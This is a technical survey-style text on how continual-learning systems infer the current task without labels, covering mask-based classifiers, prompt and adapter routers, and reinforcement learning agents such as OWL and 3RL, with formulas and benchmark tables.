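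In domain-incremental learning every task has the same classes, so the wrong task can still lead to the right answer. All the terms of the sum stay, as Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) show in *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning*:

$$P(\text{class } j \mid x) = \sum_k P(\text{task } k \mid x) \cdot P(\text{class } j \mid x, \text{task } k)$$

Suppose a system has learned to recognise animals in summer photos and then in winter photos. It gives a new photo a probability of 0.6 of being from summer, and it gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if the photo is from summer and 0.8 if it is from winter. The overall probability of "dog" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. If the system also had to name the season, its best answer would be "dog, summer", with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

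Wang and colleagues bound the loss in this case by $\delta + \epsilon + \log t$, where $t$ is the number of tasks. With ten tasks, $\log t$ is 2.3, so the bound would allow the right class a probability as low as 10% even if $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ were both zero. The $\log t$ term isn't needed, because the sum is at least as large as its term for the true task, which is the class-incremental probability. So $\delta + \epsilon$ is already a valid bound.

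For a system that picks one task and uses only that task's model, the matching formula for accuracy is

$$A = q\,a + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is the accuracy of task prediction, $a$ is the accuracy with the right task's model and $b$ is the accuracy with a wrong one. With $q = 0.80$ and $a = 0.95$, a $b$ of 0.70 gives 90%. If the wrong model does no better than guessing among ten digits, $b$ is 0.10 and the result is 78%. Class-incremental learning with a separate head per task is the case where $b = 0$. Measuring $b$ takes one extra test run with deliberately wrong tasks, and it tells a developer whether a better task predictor is worth building.

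### Recognising inputs from other tasks

One way to find the task is to ask each task's model whether the input looks like its own training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and they had studied it for years as a way to make classifiers reject inputs of unknown kinds. If the detector for task $k$ gives a probability $d_k(x)$ that the input belongs there, dividing by the total turns the detectors into a task predictor:

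$$P(\text{task } k \mid x) = \frac{d_k(x)}{\sum_i d_i(x)}$$

Kim and colleagues prove that the two problems bound each other. A good task predictor can serve as the detector for every task with no greater loss. In the other direction, if the detector for task $k$ has a loss of at most $\delta_k$ on the input, the task predictor's loss is at most

$$e^{\delta_{*}} \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

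where $\delta_{*}$ belongs to the true task. The bound goes to zero as the detectors improve, but the sum runs over all the tasks, so it gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Suppose that the right detector gives 0.95 and every other one gives 0.05. The right task then has a probability of 0.68 among ten tasks and 0.16 among a hundred. It still has the highest score, but confident false alarms would change that. If each of the other detectors had an independent 1% chance of scoring higher than the right one, the system would choose a wrong task for 9% of inputs with ten tasks and for 63% with a hundred.

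Kim and colleagues tested whether better detectors lead to better class-incremental accuracy. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random image from its own task higher than one from another task. They began with HAT, which learns a mask over the network's units for each task and blocks later training from changing the units that matter, and SupSup, which also keeps a mask for each task. Both forget almost nothing when the task is known. The researchers then kept the masks but trained each task with CSI, a detection method that teaches the network to tell its own images from altered copies, such as rotated ones, which stand in for unfamiliar inputs. The baseline was DER++, the replay method from Buzzega and colleagues, with 2,000 stored images. The results are for CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with networks trained from scratch.

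| System | Detector AUC | Within-task accuracy | Accuracy over all 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 77.7 | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| HAT with CSI | 84.5 | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup | 79.2 | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| SupSup with CSI | 86.8 | 93.0% | 65.1% |
| DER++ | 86.0 | 84.0% | 53.7% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of images classified correctly with the task given that stay correct when the system must also infer the task. CSI raises this share from 49% to 69% for HAT and from 51% to 70% for SupSup. It also improves within-task accuracy, but most of the gain comes from choosing the right task more often.

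A higher AUC doesn't always mean higher accuracy. DER++ has a higher AUC than HAT with CSI but a much lower final accuracy. AUC measures each detector separately, so it doesn't reflect whether one task's scores run higher than another's, the problem that arises when heads score on unrelated scales. When Kim and colleagues adjusted trained networks with ODIN, which rescales the scores and slightly alters the image at test time, accuracy and AUC rose or fell together for most methods. For learning without forgetting, however, AUC fell from 88.3 to 87.1 while accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. They attribute the rise to the rescaling, which reduced that method's strong preference for recent tasks.

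Fitting a multiplier and an offset for each task's scores on a small set of stored images also corrects the scales directly. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes in five tasks, this raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 45.7% to 51.7%. On Split MNIST, it raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.9%, enough to overtake replay methods such as iCaRL, at 96.0%. SupSup with CSI reached only 80.7% on Split MNIST. Its within-task accuracy was 99.0%, so nearly all its errors came from choosing the wrong task.

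### SupSup, one mask per task

SupSup, short for "supermasks in superposition", starts from a network with fixed random weights, each either $+c$ or $-c$, where $c$ is constant within a layer. For each task, training learns only a mask $M^i$ of zeros and ones that selects which connections to keep. Training gives every connection a score, keeps those whose scores pass a cut-off, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Earlier work had found that a large random network contains smaller networks that perform well without any weight training. Since everything the tasks share is fixed, learning a new task can't damage an old one.

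With a task label, the system simply applies the right mask. Without one, Wortsman and colleagues look for the mask that gives the most confident prediction. They blend all $k$ masks, each with a weight $\alpha_i$ that starts at $1/k$, and compute the network's output with the blend:

$$p(\alpha) = f\Big(x,\; W \odot \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i M^i\Big)$$

Here $W$ holds the random weights, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask value. The derivative $\partial H / \partial \alpha_i$ is the rate at which the output's entropy $H$, a measure of its uncertainty, changes as mask $i$ gets a larger share of the blend. A single backward pass computes this derivative for all the masks. The fast search picks the mask with the most negative derivative. If the derivatives for three masks were −0.50, 0.10 and −0.05, it would pick the first.

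A slower search repeatedly drops the half of the masks that reduce entropy least and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, until one mask is left. For 2,500 tasks this takes about 12 rounds, whereas trying every mask separately would take 2,500 forward passes.

On Permuted MNIST with 250 scrambling patterns, SupSup's fast search on single images was 94.91% accurate, against an upper bound of 96.61%. It had to identify both the digit and the pattern, a choice among 2,500 answers. A variant of EWC had got only about a third right with ten patterns. With a smaller network, SupSup still scored 93.45% on 2,500 patterns, about a point below its upper bound.

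The search needs more output units than there are classes. After 250 tasks, accuracy on the ten digits was 57.03% with 25 output units, 92.84% with 100, and 95.66% with 200. During training, each mask learns to lower the scores of the surplus units, but only for images from its own task. When an image is run through the wrong mask, some probability stays on the surplus units, which raises the entropy. A different search objective, which uses only the surplus units, reached 88.19% accuracy with 25 output units.

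SupSup can also open masks without any labels in training. Every 100 batches, the system applies a softmax to the negative derivatives, which gives each mask a share $\nu_i$. If the data belong to none of the known tasks, the shares should be about equal, at $1/k$ each. The system therefore opens a new mask when

$$k \cdot \max_i \nu_i < 1 + \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon = 1/8$. With ten masks, this means opening a new one unless some mask has a share of at least 11.25%. (With one mask the left side is always 1, so the rule as written always opens a second.) After 2,000 patterns this version was as accurate as the one that had training labels, at 93.45%, though it only had to name the digit. At 2,500 it fell to 92.54%, because Wortsman and colleagues allowed no more than 2,500 masks and the system presumably spent more than one on some tasks.

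### When confidence misleads

Permuted MNIST makes this search look better than it is, because with the wrong mask the image is effectively noise and the network's answer is uncertain. Photographs are harder, because a mask trained only to tell cats from dogs may give "dog" a very high probability for a picture of a truck. Wortsman and colleagues report that task inference fails when models are overconfident on the wrong task, and that this limited SupSup on harder problems.

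Kim and colleagues measured this failure on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. When SupSup searched for the task one image at a time, its accuracy was 50.2%. Running every mask and taking the highest class score across all of them raised accuracy to 62.6%. Kim and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to a search designed for whole batches, but Wortsman and colleagues used single images in most of their experiments, so overconfidence is the more likely explanation. The same change improved the hypernetwork from von Oswald and colleagues, which also picks the task by entropy, from 49.3% to 53.4%.

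How well an input fits a task can be misleading unless it is compared with how well the input fits the other tasks. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the input is a single number. Values from task A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and values from all the other tasks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The value 0 fits task A better than the value 1 does. But 0 is ten times as likely under the other tasks as under A, while 1 is practically impossible under the others. A system that uses only the fit to task A would therefore wrongly rank 0 as more likely than 1 to come from A.

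The remedy is to compare the two likelihoods:

$$S_t(x) = \log \frac{p_t(x)}{p_{\text{other}}(x)}$$

To decide whether an input belongs to a task, a learner can use the ratio of the input's likelihood under that task to its likelihood under the other tasks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test with the same rate of false rejections catches more inputs from the other tasks. An ordinary out-of-distribution detector can't use this ratio, because no one can estimate the distribution of everything outside the training data. In class-incremental learning the alternatives are just the other tasks, and a few stored images from each are enough to estimate their distribution.

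Lin and colleagues estimate both likelihoods from the network's features. For the task itself, they use the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. For the other tasks, they use the distance to the nearest stored images. They combine the result with the highest class score from the task's own head, so that the total is high if either part is high. A softmax with a temperature of 0.05 turns the totals into probabilities, so a lead of 0.1 makes one task about seven times as probable as another. The stored images also help train each task's model, which has an extra output class called "other".

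The tests of TPL used five sequences built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet without the 389 classes that resemble the test data. The final accuracies below are averages over the five sequences.

| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| HAT, highest class score | 63.41% |
| HAT with a standard detector on the class scores | 68.69% |
| HAT with the likelihood ratio | 71.25% |
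| TPL, both combined | 76.21% |
| Joint training on all classes | 81.27% |

When the number of stored images was halved, from 2,000 to 1,000 for the larger datasets, TPL's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, to 75.56%, while iCaRL's fell from 66.12% to 63.60%. TPL probably needs fewer images because its masks already prevent forgetting, so it uses the stored images only to estimate roughly where the other tasks' data lie.

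### Routing among prompts and adapters

Systems that build on a pre-trained transformer usually freeze it and train a few extra parameters, such as prompts or adapters. A prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors joined to the input of one or more layers. An adapter is a small block of trainable weights beside a layer. If each task has its own prompt or adapter, the system has to choose one for every input, a choice called routing.

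The simplest router compares the input with something stored for each task. S-Prompt, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested, passes the image through the frozen network without a prompt and picks the task whose stored average features are closest. The method depends on how well the pre-trained features separate the tasks. With features from self-supervised pre-training, which uses no class labels, this kind of router picked the right task less than 40% of the time.

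The effect of routing errors depended on the output layer. S-Prompt has a separate head for each task, so choosing the wrong task gives a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues built a variant with one head for all classes, and it did much better with the same weak routing. The wrong prompt apparently changes the features only a little, so a head that covers every class can still find the right class.

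HiDe-Prompt trains the router, a small classifier that predicts the task. It summarizes each class's features by a mean and a covariance. Whenever a new task arrives, it draws artificial features from these summaries and retrains both the router and the shared output layer on them. The router reached up to 67.74% accuracy. The table gives final accuracy with features from a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21K with iBOT, a self-supervised method.

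| Parts of HiDe-Prompt in use | Split CIFAR-100 | Split ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Improved task prompts only | 78.86% | 55.16% |
| With the trained router | 80.77% | 55.19% |
| With the retrained output layer | 84.23% | 60.01% |
| With both | 90.21% | 70.44% |

On ImageNet-R, the better router added 0.03 points when the output layer was poor and more than ten points when it was good. A developer who tests a router with a badly balanced output layer could easily conclude that routing doesn't matter.

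*One Adapter, Many Tasks* (Fu, Lou and Yu, 2026) presents FACET, which keeps a single adapter for all tasks. A context vector representing the task determines a matrix that rescales and mixes the adapter's internal features. During training, the task number sets the vector. At test time, a linear classifier in each transformer block computes class probabilities for every task, and the block uses the task whose probabilities have the lowest entropy. While learning a new task, the system also passes the new images through the adapter under the contexts of old tasks and penalises any change in the resulting features, so it needs no stored images.

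Researchers measure how much routing errors reduce accuracy by comparing a model's accuracy when it is given the true task label, called an oracle label, with its accuracy when it infers the task. The difference is the oracle gap. Fu and colleagues also tested random and deliberately wrong contexts, all on ImageNet-R, with its 200 classes split into 10, 20 or 50 tasks.

| | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
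|---|---|---|---|
| Router finds the right task | 53.83% | 49.05% | 15.21% |
| Accuracy with the inferred task | 80.66% | 79.97% | 76.63% |
| Accuracy with the oracle label | 86.38% | 81.62% | 78.72% |
| Accuracy with a random task | 78.07% | 75.80% | 76.59% |
| Accuracy with a wrong task on purpose | 77.54% | 75.49% | 76.47% |

With 50 tasks, the router is no more useful than a random choice. With 20, it is wrong about half the time, yet the system gets 80% of its answers right. This is consistent with the theorem that good task prediction is necessary, because the theorem is about the probabilities implied by the final answer. FACET's last layer chooses among all 200 classes, and a correct class implies the correct task, so the final answers identify the task at least 80% of the time, far more often than the router does.

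The oracle gap measures something different in FACET than in a multi-head system. FACET's oracle label sets the context vector but leaves all 200 classes as possible predictions. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, knowing the task also rules out the other tasks' classes, and the gap for HAT with CSI on CIFAR-100 is 28.7 points (92.0% with the task known, 63.3% without). Comparing the sizes of these gaps therefore doesn't show which router is better.

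Conditioning on the task still helps FACET a great deal, mainly through its effect on training. On the 20-task sequence, a version without the task-dependent matrix scored 65.39%, more than 14 points below the full system. Fu and colleagues also add random noise to the context vector during training to make the adapter more robust to routing errors, which raised the score by about a point.

Language models give a router more information. CRAFT, by Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), leaves a language model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its hidden states, called interventions. Similar tasks share an intervention, and each task also has a small private one. CRAFT keeps some prompts from every task. Whenever it learns a new task, it runs the stored prompts through the model with each shared intervention whose features have changed, then refits the router, a linear classifier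 that predicts the task from the hidden states. The router doesn't forget because CRAFT refits it from scratch each time.

Hossen and colleagues tested this on TRACE, a benchmark of eight language tasks that include summarising meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and averaged its scores on all eight tasks after it had trained on the last one.

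| How the system chooses what to load | Tasks identified | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle label | supplied | 39.45 |
| Refitted classifiers | 100% | 39.45 |
| Lowest perplexity | 37.5% | 25.55 |
| Average of all shared interventions | none chosen | 32.44 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. Selecting an intervention by perplexity gave the same shared one for every task, so the choice was right only for the three tasks that used it, and the method did worse than not choosing at all.

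The classifiers' perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The tasks differ in language, subject and format, and the prompts include instructions, which can identify a task much as a label does. CRAFT also uses several test prompts to make one decision per task, so 100% means eight correct decisions out of eight.

### One decision for a whole batch

Inferring the task is much easier for a group of inputs than for a single input, provided the whole group comes from the same task. Suppose there are two tasks and a router picks the right one for 60% of single images. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 images is right about 85% of the time, and a vote over 101 images about 98%.

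Wortsman and colleagues added entropy-based task inference to BatchE, a method that shares one set of weights among tasks and learns a small scaling pattern for each. On 250 Permuted MNIST tasks, accuracy was 55.74% when the task was inferred from a single image and 92.04% when it was inferred from a full batch of 128. The trained model was equally good in both cases, so the 36-point difference comes entirely from task inference.

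Even SupSup needed a batch of images to infer the task on Rotated MNIST. The 36 tasks are rotations only 10 degrees apart, and it is hard to tell from a single digit whether it has been turned by 40 degrees or 50. With 128 images and the halving search, SupSup scored 96.13%, against an upper bound of 98.01%. The batch also helps when a 6 could be an upside-down 9, because the angle can be inferred from other digits, such as 4s and 7s.

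A system that infers the task from a batch can fail when it receives one image at a time. When Kim and colleagues tested iTAML, which works this way, on single images from CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it scored 33.5%, worse than Learning without Forgetting. Batches that mix tasks also cause errors. If half of the images come from one task and half from another, a single task prediction is wrong for at least half of them.

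Whether it is legitimate to infer the task from a batch of inputs depends on the application. Consecutive frames from one camera, pages of one scanned document or messages in one conversation usually belong to the same task, and a developer who knows this should use it. But a public photo service receives unrelated images, so an experiment that groups its test images by task gives the system information it won't have in use. The grouping is in effect a weak task label, since whoever formed the groups had to know the tasks.

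### Computing, memory and stored data

| Method | Work to find the task for one input | What a new task adds | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupSup, one gradient | One forward and one backward pass | A mask | None |
| SupSup, halving, 250 tasks | About eight of each | A mask | None |
| Trying every mask, 250 tasks | 250 forward passes | A mask | None |
| TPL | One forward pass per task | Masks and an output layer | 200 to 2,000 images in all |
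| HiDe-Prompt | One pass without a prompt | A prompt, and feature statistics for each class | No images |
| FACET, long sequences | No extra pass | Output units in the auxiliary and final classifiers | None |
| CRAFT | One pass per shared intervention, for each prompt used | A private intervention and sometimes a shared one | Prompts from every task |

SupSup, HiDe-Prompt and CRAFT then need another pass to produce the answer.

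The number of passes matters most on long task sequences. MOS and TUNA keep an adapter for every task and use all of them at test time. Fu and colleagues timed them and FACET on batches of 32 images. With 50 tasks, MOS took 1.4 seconds and FACET took 0.029 seconds. With 200 tasks, MOS took 5.7 seconds and FACET took 0.037 seconds. MOS needs about 35 billion operations per image for each stored task, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

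Masks take little storage. For ImageNet split into 100 tasks of ten classes, Wortsman and colleagues stored between 66 and 195 megabytes, not counting the random weights, which can be regenerated from a seed. A separate network for each task took 10,223 megabytes. With the task label supplied, accuracy was between 86.37% and 89.58% with masks and 92.55% with separate networks.

Storing statistics instead of images doesn't always save memory. HiDe-Prompt's transformer has 768 features, so the full covariance matrix for one class contains about 295,000 distinct numbers, while a colour image at the network's input size of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000. Wang and colleagues suggest smaller descriptions, such as a variance for each feature, or about five centres per class, which performed about as well as the single bell-shaped distribution. Privacy is a better reason to keep statistics,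 since nobody can look at a covariance matrix and recognise a patient. CRAFT keeps old prompts, which could be a problem where users' text is confidential. Its interventions are small, though, and on a 15-task sequence it stored 6.36 million parameters, compared with 15.73 million for a separate intervention per task.

### Systems without a router

Many class-incremental systems classify an input without choosing a task. SLCA trains the pre-trained network with a low learning rate and then rebalances the output layer, and FeCAM uses a classifier that accounts for how each class's features vary. Others train a LoRA module, a small low-rank addition to the network's weights, for each task and merge all the modules into one model. Fu and colleagues compared both kinds of system with systems that use task-specific parts, starting all of them from the same pre-trained transformer and measuring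 final accuracy over all classes.

| Method | Router or task-specific parts | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | OmniBenchmark, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeCAM | No | 71.05% | 87.04% | not run |
| SLCA | No | 76.63% | 90.07% | not run |
| SD-LoRA, merged | No | 75.26% | 85.18% | did not converge |
| OPCM-LoRA, merged | No | 77.62% | 91.18% | 28.43% |
| TUNA | Yes | 77.45% | 90.74% | 59.14% |
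| MOS | Yes | 77.93% | 89.25% | 63.51% |
| FACET | Yes | 79.97% | 91.31% | 65.95% |

On CIFAR-100 the best merged model is within 0.13 points of FACET, too small a gap to justify building a router. On ImageNet-R the gap is a little over two points. Merging fails on the 200-task sequence, probably because one set of weights has to combine 200 modules that may conflict. Most of FACET's advantage there seems to come from training the adapter under separate contexts and protecting each one from later changes. The advantage doesn't prove that FACET's routing is good, since on 50 tasks a random context did just as well.

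Without pre-training, the method closest to a router in accuracy is a growing network. DER, which is unrelated to DER++, adds a new feature extractor for each task and classifies with all of them together, so it doesn't need to infer the task. In Lin and colleagues' tests from scratch, it averaged 54.2%, compared with 57.5% for the router TPL. But Kim and colleagues counted 117.6 million parameters for DER after 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, compared with 44.6 million for HAT with CSI and 11.6 million for SupSup with CSI, which both use masks. DER also averaged 61.4% over their six task sequences, while the calibrated versions of those two systems averaged 67.9% and 64.9%.

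## Finding the task from history and reward in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent can try to work out which task it is in by acting and seeing what happens. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number whose total it tries to maximise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

Agents need evidence from their rewards to identify the task because tasks often look the same at the start. In image classification, new classes usually come with new images, but in reinforcement learning the rewards can change while the agent's observations stay the same. Kessler and colleagues give the example of a grid of four rooms where the goal is in the room below the agent in one task and in the room to its left in another. The agent should move down in the first task and left in the second, but it can't tell which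 task it is in from a single observation.

### The task as a hidden variable

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent with several tasks faces several of these processes and doesn't know which one is running. Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999), in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, called this a hidden-mode Markov decision process. It has a small number of modes, each a decision process of its own, and the mode changes over time with fixed probabilities. If $m$ is the mode, $s$ the visible state and $a$ the action, then

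$$P(m', s' \mid m, s, a) = P(m' \mid m) \cdot P(s' \mid m', s, a)$$

where the primes mark the next step. The action doesn't appear in $P(m' \mid m)$, so nothing the agent does can change the task.

This is a special case of partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the true state, and it is much easier to learn than the general case. With 3 modes, 100 visible states and 4 actions, a model of the special case has 3 × 100 × 4 × 100 = 120,000 transition probabilities for the states and 9 for the modes. A general model that treats every pair of mode and state as a separate state has 300 × 4 × 300 = 360,000. Choi and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns the smaller model with less data and time than the general model needs.

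An agent that knows the model can keep a probability $b(m)$ for each mode and update it after every step:

$$b'(m') \propto P(r, s' \mid m', s, a) \sum_m P(m' \mid m) \, b(m)$$

Suppose that pressing a lever produces a reward 80% of the time in mode 1 and 20% of the time in mode 2, and that the agent initially considers the two modes equally likely. One reward raises the probability of mode 1 from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. If the mode also has a 10% chance of switching before each press, the second reward raises the probability only to 92%, because the possible switch first lowers it from 80% to 74%.

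An agent with a task label can choose its action from the label and the current state. Without the label, the best action can depend on all the states, actions and rewards so far.

### OWL: one head per task and a bandit to choose

OWL, the agent from Kessler and colleagues, stores a separate policy for each task and chooses among them by trying them out. Its network estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward expected after taking it, with later rewards counting slightly less. All tasks share the early layers, and each task has its own linear head. For continuous actions, a second network with the same layout holds the policies.

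While OWL trains on a task, it updates the shared layers and that task's head under an EWC penalty that protects earlier tasks. When the task ends, it computes a new penalty and empties its replay store. Otherwise the store would contain the same state and action with different rewards, and the network would learn a compromise, like the pendulum that settled halfway between its two targets. Each task appeared three times in the experiments, so OWL needed the current task's label during training, as well as a signal when the task changed.

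At test time OWL gets no label and treats the choice of head as a multi-armed bandit problem, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a head at random from the current probabilities, which start out equal.
2. Take the action that head recommends, and observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. Compute how far off the head's prediction was. For discrete actions the error is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a') - Q_i(s, a)$, where $Q_i$ is head $i$'s value estimate and $\gamma$, here 0.99, discounts later rewards.
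4. Add $\eta \, g_i / p_i$ to the head's score, where $\eta$ is a step size, $p_i$ is the head's current probability and $g_i$ is larger when the error is smaller. Then recompute the probabilities, which are proportional to the exponentials of the scores.

The bandit therefore comes to favour the head with the smallest prediction errors, even if another head has earned more reward. This helps in a maze where the only reward is at the goal. No head earns anything on the way there, but a head trained on another maze will predict a reward at the wrong tile, and its error jumps when none arrives. However, a head from a task with rare rewards predicts values near zero almost everywhere and so has small errors, and Kessler and colleagues warn that the bandit may choose it too often.

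### OWL against experience replay

The main tests used MiniGrid, a set of simulated mazes in which the agent sees only a small patch of the grid and gets a reward for reaching a green tile. The baseline, experience replay, trains one network with one head on stored experience from all the tasks. After three rounds of training on three mazes, with a million steps per maze in each round, OWL did almost as well without the task label as with it, while experience replay failed. Kessler and colleagues then trained on two sets of five tasks. The table gives the median success rate over ten runs.

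| Agent | Five single-wall mazes | Three single-wall mazes, two with a door and key |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, no label at test | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL with the label | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL with the label, without EWC | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| A separate replay store and head for each task | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The label added 26 points on one set of tasks and nothing on the other. Experience replay had neither a label nor a memory of earlier steps, so it could not have solved tasks that look alike, no matter what data it stored. Its results varied a lot, and a quarter of its runs on the single-wall mazes scored 0.61 or better. Even with the label, OWL scored 14 points below the last row on the single-wall mazes and 39 points below it on the other set. Kessler and colleagues attribute this gap at least partly to forgetting, which EWC did not fully prevent.

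The bandit had no clear advantage over an agent that picked a head at random at every step, which also did well. The bandit beat random choice on the single-wall mazes with a p-value of 0.06, which Kessler and colleagues call significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and there was no significant difference on the other set. Choosing the head with the highest predicted value failed, probably because the heads' predictions are on different scales, like the output scores of separately trained classifier heads. OWL also solved up to 40% of 100 single-wall mazes it had never seen, about four times as many as experience replay, but there too the bandit did no better than random choice. Choosing the wrong head matters less in mazes, because an agent that takes a wrong turn can go back.

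### What trying the wrong heads costs

Suppose an agent has $K$ heads and tries them in random order. It needs $n$ steps to tell whether a head is the right one, and a wrong head earns $\Delta$ less per step than the right one. On average it tries $(K-1)/2$ wrong heads first, so the search costs

$$C = \frac{K-1}{2} \cdot n \cdot \Delta$$

With five heads, four steps per trial, and a reward of 1 per step for the right head and 0 for the others, the agent tries two wrong heads on average and loses 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 points of reward. That is 8% of the reward available in a 100-step episode and 40% in a 20-step episode. If a wrong head loses 1 point per step instead of earning nothing, the loss doubles to 16. With 50 heads, the search would take 98 steps on average, and in half of all 100-step episodes the agent would never try the right head.

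An agent given the correct label avoids all of $C$ each time the task changes. OWL updates only the score of the head that acted, but an agent without a label could check every head's prediction against the same step, whichever head chose the action, so it wouldn't need a separate trial for each head. It couldn't distinguish two heads on a step where they make the same prediction.

### 3RL: a summary of recent steps in place of the label

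Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the separate policies. Their agent, 3RL (replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning), uses a recurrent network to read the last few states, actions and rewards one step at a time and carry a summary forward. The policy and value networks receive this summary as an extra input, where a task label could go. 3RL also replays experience from old tasks. Its training objective doesn't include identifying the task, so it learns to extract whatever helps it earn reward.

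They compared 3RL with four other agents built on the same learning algorithm and the same kind of replay.

| Agent | Gets a task label | How it adapts to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Replay only | No | Only through the current state |
| Task ID | Yes | The label is an extra input |
| Multi-head | Yes | The label picks the output heads |
| Label-free multi-head | No | It uses the most confident policy head and the value head with the highest estimate |
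| 3RL | No | The summary of recent steps is an extra input |

One test was a synthetic problem in which the agent moves through a space and its reward is a quadratic function of its position, with a different function for each task. In one dimension, an agent that gets rewards of −9, −4 and −1 at positions 0, 1 and 2 can work out that the function is $-(s-3)^2$ and that it should go to 3. The first reward alone wouldn't reveal this. In 32 dimensions, the largest number tested, the function has about 560 unknown coefficients, while the recurrent network saw at most 16 steps, so it can't have worked out the whole function. It may have learned to keep moving in directions that had raised the reward. That works in every task, whereas an agent that relies on the label has to memorise where each peak is.

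Caccia and colleagues ran about 80,000 trials with randomly chosen settings. In the middle half of the runs by performance, 3RL ranked above replay and Task ID when training was short or the space had many dimensions. They had also expected its lead to grow with the number of tasks, but it didn't. Among the best 10% of runs, no method stood out overall, although 3RL led in the hardest case they examined, with 32 tasks in 32 dimensions. For the most part, then, 3RL was easier to tune than the agents with labels, but well-tuned agents of both kinds did about equally well.

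The other test was Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as reaching, grasping and pushing. One sequence had ten tasks with a million training steps each, and another had 20 tasks with half a million each. On both, 3RL had a higher success rate than the other continual learners, including those given task labels. On the longer sequence, it was also the only method to match a version of itself trained on all 20 tasks together. Caccia and colleagues attribute the result to less conflict between tasks, measured by how much the weight changes computed from different training examples differ. Agents with less conflict tended to succeed more often, and the correlation between conflict and success was −0.75.

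### Separating the label from the extra capacity

A multi-head agent has two advantages over plain replay, since it has more output weights and it knows the task. The label-free multi-head agent has the same number of heads but no label, so it lets us split the gain:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{MH}} - A_{\text{replay}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{A_{\text{MH}} - A_{\text{label-free MH}}}_{\text{label}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{label-free MH}} - A_{\text{replay}}}_{\text{capacity}}$$

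If plain replay succeeded 30% of the time, the label-free version 38% and the multi-head agent 50% (invented figures), capacity would account for 8 percentage points of the multi-head agent's advantage over plain replay, and the label for the other 12.

The 12-point difference depends on how the label-free agent picks its heads. For value heads, it takes the highest estimate, and a similar rule failed in OWL's experiments. A better rule would raise the 38% and shrink the share credited to the label. The label also makes each head specialise in one task during training. Without it, the heads may all learn much the same thing, which wastes the extra capacity. The difference therefore measures what the label adds to one simple way of guessing the task, and a recurrent agent may recover much of that difference.

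### Can an agent without labels beat one with them?

An agent that has both the task label and its own history can ignore the label, so the best possible agent with both is at least as good as the best possible agent with history alone. When 3RL beats a labelled agent, the labelled agent must have lacked something else or learned badly.

The Task ID and multi-head agents got the label but no history, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Caccia and colleagues also tried a recurrent network with multiple heads on the ten-task sequence, and the combination was no improvement. On that benchmark the history seems to have made the label redundant. When a separate agent learned each task, adding a recurrent network lowered performance by 8.2% on average, so its benefit appeared only when one network had to learn many tasks.

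The result is good evidence that an agent can do without a test-time label when a few steps are enough to identify the task, but weak evidence for tasks that take longer to tell apart. Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the task in Meta-World is fairly easy. Even so, the continual learners mastered only four of the ten tasks in the shorter sequence, and separate networks, which need a label to select the right one, remained the upper reference for performance. 3RL also needed a signal during training when the task changed, because it stored current and old experience separately. Caccia and colleagues suggest replaying recent experience more often to avoid this.

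### Label-free agents in 2025 and 2026

Agents that learn without task labels were still uncommon in 2025. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists task-free learning as an open challenge and notes that most methods assume the tasks are given and have clear boundaries. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the limited progress to the difficulty of recognising task changes.

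Some later work changes how the agent summarises its history. If the task stays fixed, the order of past steps doesn't affect what the agent can infer about the task from them, just as the three rewards in the quadratic example give the same curve in any order. A recurrent network has to learn to ignore order, whereas the memory in *MATE* (2026) does so by design. This suits a task that stays fixed while the agent gathers evidence. If the task can change midway, recent steps should count for more, as in the lever example with switching.

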